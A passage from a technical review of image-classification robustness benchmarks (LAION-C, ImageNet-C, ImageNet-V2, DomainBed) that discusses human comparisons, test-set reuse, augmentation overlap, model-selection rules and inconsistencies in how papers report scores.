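where Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C is less like LAION as a whole. But the FID can't show that the distortions are absent from LAION. A million mosaics among 400 million images would hardly change the mean or covariance, yet a million examples would be plenty to learn from.

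The paper also treats difficulty as a sign of novelty. Models score much lower on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, where their scores have levelled off. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers tuned LAION-C to be hard. Very heavy blur can also make a photograph hard to classify, even for a model trained on millions of blurred photographs.

A fine-tuning experiment suggests how much exposure to the distortions would matter. The researchers fine-tuned a large CLIP model on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with LAION-C's six distortions, and its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%. (The paper's breakdown by level gives different starting values for shapes and stickers, so the gains on those two are less certain.) The distorted images therefore still contain enough information to classify most of them. If developers trained on these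 distortions, which the researchers ask them not to do, LAION-C would quickly stop testing how models handle unfamiliar images.

A model's training method can also prepare it for a distortion that is absent from its training images. The two models with the highest overall scores belong to the EVA family, which is trained partly to fill in hidden patches of images. Shapes and stickers also hide parts of an image, and the paper suggests this training as one possible reason for high scores on those distortions.

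**LAION-C separates models more widely than the older sets do.** The reported standard deviation is about 27 points on LAION-C, against an average of about 10 on other common shifted sets. That comparison used nine models pretrained on LAION, not all 58, and the 27 points probably include differences between distortion levels as well as between models. The main results cover 16 models, from old ImageNet networks to the strongest ones, and their overall scores have a standard deviation of only about 16 points.

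Individual scores support the claim better. Among models with ImageNet accuracies between 85% and 90%, LAION-C scores run from 36.4% to 67.5%. LAION-C also ranks some models differently from ImageNet-C. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so they order about one pair of models in six differently.

### What it means that models beat people

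The human results come from 19 students, who each classified 600 images in a dark laboratory, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The warm-up used different distortions so that nobody could practise on the ones in the test.

The best model overall scored 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0%, or 55.2% when only the best person on each distortion is counted. The researchers conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, whereas a few years earlier people far outperformed models on distorted images.

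The models' overall lead over people on LAION-C depends on the mix of distortions, and comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. People did better than the models on mosaics and very slightly better on glitched images, and they beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines. If LAION-C had included only the first three distortions in the table, the best people would have scored slightly higher than the models.

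The "best person" on each test was the best of only about six people, because each student saw just two of the six distortions. More participants would probably have raised the top human score, and a longer viewing time might have raised it too.

The models may also classify images correctly without recognising the object. At the strongest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object. The researchers think some models use what remains of the background, which is a useful cue on ImageNet photographs but could mislead a model elsewhere.

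Models and people also make different mistakes. The paper measures this with error consistency,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 52% of images, so κ is 0. The highest values in the study were around 0.45, which would correspond to agreement on about 74% of images in this example. A model can therefore outscore people and still fail on images that they find easy.

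### Does it matter where robustness comes from?

Few people will ever need to classify a photograph covered with a thousand stars and circles. LAION-C uses six such artificial distortions as a stand-in for challenges that nobody has foreseen. This works only if a model's accuracy on these distortions predicts its accuracy on others, and the benchmark's own results give some reason to doubt that it does. BEiT-v2, a large model, had the second-highest accuracy of the 16 models on stickers (43.8%) and the second-lowest on geometric shapes (11.8%), although both distortions cover the object. If accuracy on one predicts accuracy on the other so poorly for this model, neither is likely to predict its accuracy on images from an unfamiliar medical scanner.

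ImageNet-C has better support in this respect, because results on its artificial blur tracked results on real blurry photographs. Its corruptions are common, which makes them more relevant to everyday use but also means they appear in the training data of web-trained models.

A user with blurry photographs has no reason to rate a model lower for having trained on blur. Training on shifted images is often the most effective remedy for a shift that developers can foresee. In the 2024 experiment, replacing 13 million of 57 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by more than 18 points without reducing accuracy on photographs.

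The source of a classifier's robustness matters more when the classifier will be used on images unlike any in its training data, or when a paper credits a new design or training method with a gain that could have come from the training images.

### Which older sets still separate leading models

A test set is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that chance and wrong labels account for most of the remaining differences. Recent results suggest that ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch aren't saturated yet. *TuringViT* (2026), from the carmaker Xpeng, compares five image encoders, which are networks that convert pictures into numbers for other systems to use. As zero-shot classifiers, they scored between 75.3% and 84.4% on ObjectNet and between 69.8% and 75.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. These ranges are much wider than the sampling error, which is about 0.3 points or less for sets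 of this size.

These may not be the highest scores of 2026, because the comparison covers only encoders and Xpeng made it to show the strengths of its own encoder. ObjectNet is probably the more informative of the two sets. Its scores span a wider range, the top one is still about ten points below the 95% reported for people, and LAION-400M contained no near copies of ObjectNet's images. Differences on ImageNet-Sketch may partly reflect how many sketches each encoder saw in training. TuringViT's training images came partly from LAION-2B, a larger collection from the same project as LAION-400M.

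The evidence is less clear for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another paper from Xpeng, reports that Meta's PE-Core and Google's SigLIP2 have the highest average zero-shot accuracy over ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. That average can't show which of the five sets still distinguish the best models from one another.

In 2021, the best CLIP model scored about 89% on ImageNet-R, leaving at most about 11 points for later models to gain. On ImageNet-A it scored between 77% and 78%, 12 to 13 points below a rough estimate of the accuracy of the graduate students who built the set. ImageNet-R therefore probably separates today's leading models least, but confirming this would require current scores on each set.

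## Overfitting to a robustness benchmark

A model overfits a benchmark when its gain on the benchmark does not carry over to new data of the kind the benchmark represents. This can happen even if the model never trains on a test image, because researchers may develop models against the same test images for years, train on alterations that resemble the test corruptions, or use accuracy on the shifted test set to choose which version of a model to report. Each of these needs its own check. For example, applying ImageNet-C's corruptions to new photographs could show that a model fits the old photographs too closely, but not that it handles only those 15 corruptions.

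### Years of reuse, and a new ImageNet test

ImageNet's organisers withhold the labels of the official test set, so researchers use the 50,000 validation images both to develop models and to report results. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) warns that this can produce models specialised to the benchmark. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that the official example code for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit, measures accuracy on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the most accurate version of the network.

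Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured the damage by building ImageNet-V2, a new test set that no developer could have tuned against. They followed ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could:

1. They searched Flickr for each class, keeping to photographs uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's.
2. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select every image that contained the named object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*.
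3. They mixed original validation images into the grids, to measure selection frequencies for those too.
4. For each class, they drew ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the original images.
5. They checked the result by hand and removed wrong labels.

On these 10,000 images, models were on average 11.8 points less accurate than on the original ones. If S is a model's accuracy on the old images and T its accuracy on the new ones, the drop has three parts:

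S − T = (S − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − T)

Here A is the model's accuracy on all the images that the original procedure could have produced, and A′ is the same for the new procedure. The first part is the effect of reuse, the second is the effect of differences between the two procedures' images, and the third is sampling error, which is at most about one percentage point for a set of this size.

The first two parts are impossible to separate for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones if reusing those images had caused the drop.

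| Model | Original images | New images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The more accurate models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than the weaker ones did. PNASNet, the most accurate model on the original images, beats AlexNet by 26.4 points on those images and 28.2 on the new ones, so almost none of the progress between the two models was specific to the old test set. The models' ranking also barely changed. The difference in losses was larger on a new test set for CIFAR-10, where the best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5.

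This rules out the worst kind of overfitting, in which scores rise but real accuracy doesn't. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a constant penalty. If reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by two points, for example, the models' ranking and the gains from one to the next would be the same.

The smaller losses of the better models are also weaker evidence than they seem. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple theory in which every image has a difficulty τ, every model has a skill s, and the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty varies normally around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

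Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Raising the mean difficulty therefore moves every model down by the same distance on the probit scale. For the eight ImageNet models in the paper's summary of results, that distance is 0.31 to 0.36. A uniform move of 0.34 would take one model from 56.5% to 43.0% and another from 82.9% to 72.9%, so the better model would lose 3.5 points less even if the images were just uniformly harder. This effect could mask extra overfitting in the later models, but only a little, because the difference between 0.31 and 0.36 corresponds to only about two points of accuracy.

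Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in accuracy to the images instead. They drew two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, changing only the required selection frequency. On images with a frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop was only 3.2 points. On the ten most frequently selected images per class, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Across their test sets, changing this one selection step moved accuracy by 14 points.

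### A noisy measurement behind the drop

The main version of ImageNet-V2 was supposed to match the original images on selection frequency, and the researchers measured averages of 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the originals. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) argues that this apparent match resulted from using so few workers per image.

Suppose each image is either clear, meaning 90% of all possible workers would select it, or ambiguous, meaning 60% would. The original test set, which ImageNet's makers had already filtered, has 800 clear images and 200 ambiguous ones. The unfiltered Flickr pool has 200 clear images and 800 ambiguous ones. Ten workers look at each image, and the researchers match images from the two sets that eight of the ten selected.

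A clear image gets exactly eight votes 19% of the time and an ambiguous one 12% of the time. Among original images with eight votes, about 155 are clear and 24 ambiguous, and their average true selection frequency is 86%. Among Flickr images with eight votes, about 39 are clear and 97 ambiguous, and their average is 69%. Every image in both groups has an observed frequency of 80%, but the Flickr images are considerably harder. Both measurements are unbiased for any single image, and the bias appears because ambiguous images that get eight votes by chance are much more common in the Flickr pool.

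Using more workers per image reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, if a set is matched with n workers per image, a share n/(n + k) of it resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles unfiltered Flickr. The value of k depends on how selection frequencies vary in the pool. In their illustration k is 4, so with ten workers, 71% of the set would resemble ImageNet.

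To test the idea on the real data, they had 40 new workers look at each image. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the ImageNet-V2 images 80.7%, which reversed the order of the first measurement. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the second team accepted only workers with good records. This is unlikely to explain the reversal, since workers didn't know which set an image came from. In the first team's data, repeating the matching with five workers per image instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts.

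Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what accuracy on ImageNet-V2 would have been if the match had worked. They reweighted the new images to give them the original distribution of selection frequencies:

corrected accuracy = sum over s of (accuracy on new images with selection frequency s) × (share of original images with selection frequency s)

Doing this with frequencies measured from 40 workers cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those frequencies are still noisy, so a weaker form of the same bias remains. A standard statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5. The last figure depends on the shape of the fitted curves, although the researchers report that changing the number of parameters made little difference.

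The correction lowers the slope of new accuracy against old from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so the better models no longer clearly lose less accuracy on the new set. But it also reduces the amount of overfitting that reuse could have caused. The remaining 3.6-point gap includes the effects of both reuse and every other difference between the two sets, which Engstrom and colleagues could not separate. Unless the new images were easier in some other respect, reuse can't have inflated the average score by more than about 3.6 points.

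Both teams attribute most of the drop to harder images but disagree about how those images got into ImageNet-V2. If the second account is right, ImageNet-V2 isn't a faithful copy of the original test, so the 12-point drop doesn't prove that classifiers fail on such a copy. Trained people did about equally well on both sets in the 2020 study of human accuracy, so the images are harder mainly for networks. The dispute affects comparisons of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 much less, because the baseline models were tested on the same hard images.

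### Why reuse did so little harm

Statistical theory gives some idea of how bad reuse could be. Suppose researchers fix M models before looking at n test images. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is then within

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of the model's true accuracy on such images. With δ at 5% and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the bound is 0.6 points for one model and only 1.3 points for a million. With the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, it is 1.6 points for one model and 3.4 for a million. Small shifted test sets therefore leave more room for overfitting.

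However, researchers use each score to decide which model to try next, so M has to include every model they might have ended up with. M could then be so large that the guarantee is worthless. Recht and colleagues suggest that M is small in practice because developers choose from a narrow range of similar models.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested for this with AI agents, whose memory researchers can wipe. One agent developed a model over many attempts, receiving a validation score after each. A second agent summarized the winning approach in a note of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent rebuilt the model from only this note and the training data. On eight tasks, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 32-token notes were largely enough to match the original performance. Such a short note can hold little information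 about the validation images, so most of the gains can't have depended on peculiarities of those images.

The researchers also deliberately caused overfitting by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result. These advantages disappeared when another agent rebuilt the model from a short note. This rebuilding test flagged every overfitted checkpoint and cleared 91% of those that were not overfitted.

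Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of a milder practice, choosing a model's settings by its test score. They trained 36,000 models on five tasks, including the image task CIFAR-10 and a close relative of image tasks, MNIST-1D, which is a simplified version of handwritten digits. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then compared those that did best on the test data with those that did best on separate validation data. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods gave the same test accuracy, almost always because they had picked the same settings. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, choosing by test score inflated the result by an average of roughly half the standard deviation between runs. Rankings hardly changed when every model received the same treatment.

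Fregonara and colleagues take this as a reason to treat test-set tuning more leniently, if papers report it. But the comparison with run-to-run noise understates the problem. Their runs differed in which images were used for training and testing, whereas papers on ImageNet share one test set and so face less noise. Noise can also raise or lower a score, while tuning on the test set can only raise it. Comparing one's own tuned method with a competitor's untuned result therefore gives an advantage that doesn't average out.

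Evidence from machine-learning competitions is similarly reassuring. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites an analysis of the competition site Kaggle in which rankings on the public leaderboard closely predicted rankings on private data, even with thousands of teams.

All of this evidence concerns test data from the same source as the training data. To check a shifted test set for the effects of reuse, researchers would need to replicate that set, for example by gathering new sketches in the same way as ImageNet-Sketch, and test both old and new models. They would also need new workers to measure the difficulty of the images after selection, to avoid repeating ImageNet-V2's mistake.

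### Training on look-alikes of the test corruptions

ImageNet-C's creators asked researchers not to train on its 15 corruptions, but they allowed other augmentations, which are random alterations that add variety to the training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that allowed augmentations can closely resemble the banned corruptions. For example, one popular method overlays several altered copies of the same picture. If the copies are slightly shifted, the result looks like motion blur, even without a blur filter. In a trial on CIFAR-10, networks trained with such geometric changes did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, while colour changes didn't help.

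To measure the resemblance, the researchers used a network trained on ordinary images. Let h(x) be the list of numbers in its last hidden layer for image x. An alteration t then has the signature

f(t) = average over images of [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

which records how t typically changes what the network computes. For a corruption c, they averaged the signatures of 100 random versions to get a centre f̄(c). They then sampled 100,000 alterations from an augmentation method and took the distance to the nearest one:

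minimal sample distance = smallest value of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖ over the sampled alterations a

They used the nearest alteration rather than the average because networks learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. An augmentation method can therefore prepare a network for a corruption even if only a few of the augmented images resemble that corruption.

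The researchers trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the corruption's distance from the training pictures was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled their training pictures. Distance failed to predict error for some corruptions, including brightness.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were most unlike ImageNet-C's by their measure. They set the severities so that a network with standard training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results. They called the benchmark ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C). In the table, a gain is how many percentage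 points lower a ResNet-50's average error rate is than with standard training.

| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (painted textures) | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT (learned noise) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
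| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Every method kept some of its gain, but the shares differ widely. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are almost tied on ImageNet-C and more than four points apart on the new set. ImageNet-C contains three kinds of noise, which suits a method that trains on noise. (The networks in the last three rows came ready-made from other papers and had different training settings, so their gains are less comparable.)

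The new corruptions aren't simply harder. Five other models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer and a network trained on Instagram pictures, had error rates on ImageNet-C-bar that ranged from 3.4 percentage points lower to 1.1 points higher than on ImageNet-C.

The remaining gains may still be somewhat overstated, because the distance measure failed to exclude one of the ten corruptions, "blue noise sample". It scatters dark pixels over the picture, much as impulse noise scatters bright ones, and every method improved on it a lot. Without it and a checkerboard pattern that particularly suited AutoAugment, the baseline network gets 57.4% of images wrong, AutoAugment 57.3% and Patch Gaussian 57.2%, so these two methods bring no real gain. DeepAugment with AugMix does much better, at 49.8%. It seems to have learned something more general, perhaps because it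 alters pictures in more varied ways.

Which augmentations are legitimate depends on what the researchers want to claim. Someone who builds a classifier for security cameras should train on blur and noise, because the cameras will produce them. Such training becomes a problem when researchers use a score on ImageNet-C as evidence of robustness to corruptions in general. Mintun and colleagues argue that an augmentation closely resembling a test corruption is then as suspect as the corruption itself. The standard is sensible, but they give no distance at which an augmentation becomes too similar, and any useful augmentation will resemble something that a classifier might encounter.

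*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that what researchers may use in training depends on how the test's shift arose. If they created it themselves, for example by rotating handwritten digits, they know in advance how the test images will differ and shouldn't train on rotations. If the shift arose naturally, they may use whatever they know about the world. Even then, the benefit may be narrow. For example, training on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not prepare a classifier for larger ones (Modas, 2022, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*).

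Testing on held-out corruption types can reveal this kind of overfitting. ImageNet-C has 3.75 million images, but for measuring how well robustness generalises to new corruption types, it is a sample of only 15. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend developing on one group of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar group. ImageNet-C's extra validation corruptions are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose. Any held-out set also stops being a useful check once developers tune models to it. They could fit ImageNet-C-bar by fine-tuning on its corruptions, as happened with LAION-C's distortions.

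### Choosing the model with the shifted test

Researchers can use the shifted images to decide which model to publish, even if nobody trains on similar images. Training the same network with different settings, or stopping it at different times, gives many candidates. The one with the highest accuracy on the shifted images will look better than a typical candidate.

Picking the best of several candidates raises the score even when they differ only in their random seed. The best of 20 normally distributed results is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet-Sketch, where the standard deviation between runs was 0.257 points, picking the best of 20 runs would add about half a point, compared with less than 0.1 points on the standard test. The advantage can be much larger when the candidates differ in settings that affect shifted accuracy. In the fine-tuning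 experiments with CLIP, two learning rates gave nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but shifted accuracies as much as 8 points apart.

The problem has received the most attention in domain generalization, the study of training on several kinds of images, called domains, and testing on another. The PACS dataset, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three of these and test on the fourth. By design, they have no validation images from the fourth domain, so it isn't obvious how to choose a method's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some papers didn't explain this choice, which may have been made using the test data. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they compare three such rules.

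| Rule | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Hold back 20% of each training domain and pick the model that does best on those images | The test images resemble the training images |
| Leave one domain out | Train without one of the training domains, test on it, repeat for each, and pick the settings with the best average | The test domain is one more of the same family |
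| Oracle | Pick the model that does best on held-back images from the test domain | Labelled test-domain images are available |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reports results under the oracle rule, which selects a model by its accuracy on data from the test domain, but does not consider the rule a valid way to run a benchmark. When applying it, the paper allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test domain and always used the network from the end of training.

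They then compared plain training with eight specialised methods on seven datasets, using a testbed they call DomainBed. Plain training pools all the training domains and minimises the average error. Every method got the same network architectures, the same augmentation and 20 random choices of settings. They repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracy averaged over the datasets.

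| Rule | Plain training | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

No specialised method beat plain training by as much as one point under any rule. Plain training also beat the best published results on the four datasets for which the researchers list them. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. The comparison with published results is weaker evidence, because most earlier work on PACS had used a smaller network.

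Comparing methods under different model-selection rules could have produced a misleadingly large gain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method meant to ignore cues that change between domains, averaged 66.0% with training-domain validation and 69.2% with the oracle. Setting IRM's oracle score against plain training's score under training-domain validation would show a gain of 2.2 points. When both methods use the same rule, IRM is 1.0 point behind with training-domain validation and 0.3 points ahead with the oracle.

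Even the 0.3 points come from a single dataset, Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to the next. There, the oracle raised IRM's accuracy from 51.8% to 70.2%, but raised that of plain training only from 52.0% to 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM was on average 1.8 points behind plain training, even with the oracle. IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST depends heavily on its settings, and validation images from the training domains don't indicate which settings to choose.

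Equal tuning budgets may have favoured plain training over more complicated methods, because twenty random trials explore two settings much more thoroughly than they explore five. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their result doesn't refute earlier work and that some methods might overtake plain training with similar improvements. Later summaries are less cautious. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed revealed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. The equal results are strong evidence that the specialised methods added little on these datasets, but they can't show which earlier papers had chosen their models on test data.

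Selecting a checkpoint by its validation accuracy on the training domains can also fail. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high accuracy on these domains often do poorly on the test domain, and suggests that spurious cues in the validation images may mislead the choice. Oracle selection, which uses labelled images from the test domain, scores about two points higher on average, which gives a rough idea of what better rules might recover. But developers without labelled images from the new domain can't use the oracle, so its score overstates what they would get.

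Some recent papers state how they choose checkpoints or settings. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reserves 20% of each training domain for choosing the checkpoint and rules out any use of target-domain data. *DSP-Reg* (2026) tunes its settings only on validation images from the training domains.

Leaks can be harder to spot than a badly chosen checkpoint. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) examines two methods, ModelGPT and SWAB, that predict which vision-language model will do best on a new task. The original evaluation held out the new task when fitting the predictor, but had already used that task's results to choose the predictor's inputs. It also used the models' ImageNet accuracies as inputs, even though ImageNet was one of the tasks to predict. Both methods scored lower without these leaks.

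Researchers can guard against this overfitting by fixing a selection rule before they see any shifted results. The rule should cover the settings, the stopping point and the random seed, and it should apply equally to the baseline. In work on ImageNet robustness, researchers could choose everything on standard images, or choose on one shifted set and keep another for the final score. The two shifted sets have to contain different images. ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so a model chosen on one has been selected partly on images that also appear in the other.

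## Comparing reported gains across papers

Two papers can report different scores for the same network. *DINOv2* (2023) reports 41.2% on ImageNet-Sketch and 33.5% on ImageNet-A for the smallest DINOv2 network. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) retested the same network and got 40.2% and 34.1%. One possible cause is the last layer, which has to be trained separately on ImageNet and depends on the training settings.

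The 2024 paper proposes a way to train a similar network on far fewer images, and the resulting network scores 39.8% on the sketches. That is 0.4 points below DINOv2's score in the same paper's tests and 1.4 points below the score DINOv2's developers published.

Readers who compare methods from different papers often subtract one gain from the other. If one paper reports a method's score A and its baseline's score a, and another reports B and b, the comparison is

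(A − a) − (B − b)

Comparing each method's gain over the baseline in its own paper removes the effect of any difference in test conditions that shifts all of a paper's scores by the same amount. It doesn't help if the conditions affect the method and its baseline differently, or if one paper's baseline was easier to beat than another's.

### Baselines that stopped training too early

A new method is often trained for longer or with stronger augmentation than its baseline, so the reported gain includes the effect of these differences as well as that of the method. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, measured how large such an effect can be in small vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others (the "attention"). Ponnock fine-tuned some models from a pretrained teacher network and trained others from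 scratch to copy only the teacher's attention.

Training stopped automatically when standard accuracy had not improved for 25 passes through the data. Three copying networks that differed only in their random seed stopped after 145, 220 and 290 of the 300 planned passes. Ponnock then reran them for all 300 passes. The table shows how far they trailed the fine-tuned networks in the share of standard accuracy retained under shift, averaged over four test sets.

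| Copying network stopped after | Deficit when stopped | Deficit after all 300 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 145 passes | 5.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 220 passes | 3.2 points | 0.1 points |
| 290 passes | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

Stopping training early accounted for more than 90% of the largest deficit. A paper that used the network whose training was stopped early as its baseline could have reported a gain of nearly six points for fine-tuning. Ponnock also compared versions of the two kinds of network with the same standard accuracy, about 88%, and found differences of at most half a point.

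A method's gain can depend on the baseline even when both have finished training. Shin and Kim combine a classifier's confidence with a second signal to detect likely errors. They tested this on two fine-tuned versions of the same transformer. The detection score rose by 0.42 points on the version where confidence alone had worked less well, and by 0.08 on the other. This score measures error detection, not accuracy, but accuracy gains can depend on the baseline in the same way.

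### Image size and cropping

The DINOv2 paper (2023) tested its networks on images 224 pixels wide. *DINOv3* (2025) tested the largest DINOv2 network on images 448 pixels wide, which have four times as many pixels. If a reader compares a DINOv2 score from the older paper with a DINOv3 score from the newer one, those two scores alone don't show how much of the difference is due to the larger images.

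When networks have different patch sizes, a comparison can match the number of patches per image or the number of pixels, but not both. DINOv3 gives every network 1,024 patches per image, which means 448 × 448 pixels for networks with 14-pixel patches and 512 × 512 for those with 16-pixel patches. The second group therefore gets about 31% more pixels.

Cropping can also affect reported accuracy. DINOv3 resized each image so that its shorter side had the target length, then kept the central square. Another common routine resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224-pixel square, which discards 23% of the area the first routine would keep and makes the object look 14% larger. In a more extreme case, Borji's ObjectNet experiment, cropping to the labelled object raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points.

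### Recompressed copies of ImageNet-C

Researchers can either download the ImageNet-C images or re-create them, according to an early version of the benchmark's paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). The downloaded images were saved as JPEGs after corruption, while images corrupted in memory skip that compression.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the two versions using two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. One copy had ordinary training, and the other was trained on images with Gaussian noise. The table shows how many percentage points the noise training added to accuracy, averaged over the five severities, for the noise and blur corruptions tested in both versions.

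| Corruption | Gain in memory | Gain on the JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +27.2 | +3.7 |
| Shot noise | +28.8 | +4.5 |
| Impulse noise | +28.4 | +3.0 |
| Defocus blur | +3.1 | +1.8 |
| Frosted-glass blur | +13.0 | +10.5 |
| Zoom blur | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Average | +17.0 | +4.4 |

The average gain was almost four times as large on images corrupted in memory as on the JPEG files, so the files did not lower every score by the same amount. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network classified 57% of the images correctly in memory and 10% from the files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The paper attributes the gap to compression artefacts. Presumably the network had learned to cope with noise that is independent at every pixel, and compression changes that pattern.

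Whether noise training helps can even depend on the file format. In the mildest fog, it lowered the network's score by 2.1 points on images held in memory but raised it by 1.6 points on images read from the files. With the mildest change in contrast, the score fell by 1.7 points in memory and rose by 1.4 on the files.

Later studies have handled this in different ways. Taori and colleagues treat the two versions as separate test conditions, and so does *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022), which reports that the discrepancies are sometimes significant. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) uses the JPEG files, as ImageNet-C's makers advise. Ponnock generated a new set and saved it as lossless PNG files. Comparisons within that study are fair, but its scores shouldn't be compared with scores on the released files.

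A result labelled "ImageNet-C" may also cover only a few of the benchmark's corruptions. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representations, runs its ImageNet-C tests only on Gaussian and shot noise at severity 4. It uses these two because they reduced accuracy consistently across networks, and it omits severity 5 because that level often hides the object. This may suit its purpose, but the results don't measure robustness to fog or blur. Using fewer photographs is much less of a problem, since the 2022 meta-analysis found that a tenth of ImageNet-C gave very good approximations of the full results.

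### Class lists and prompts

Some test sets come in several versions. ImageNet-V2 has three, and accuracy differs by as much as 14 points between the easiest and the hardest, so a score for "ImageNet-V2" is ambiguous unless the paper names the version. Most papers probably use the version matched to ImageNet on selection frequency.

ObjectNet has its own class names, which researchers have to match to ImageNet's. The 2020 paper on covariate shift adaptation dropped nine ObjectNet classes because each had more than one possible match. Researchers who keep those classes are testing on a different set of images, and have to decide which answers count as right.

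The problem is greater when a study trains on only part of ImageNet. Ponnock used 100 classes, of which ImageNet-A covers 15 and ImageNet-R covers 19. If those 15 classes are of average size, only about 560 ImageNet-A photographs remain. After full training, the fine-tuned networks led on these photographs by 2.5 to 3.8 points, or about 14 to 21 photographs. The networks also had only 100 classes to choose from, so their scores can't be compared with those of a 1,000-class classifier.

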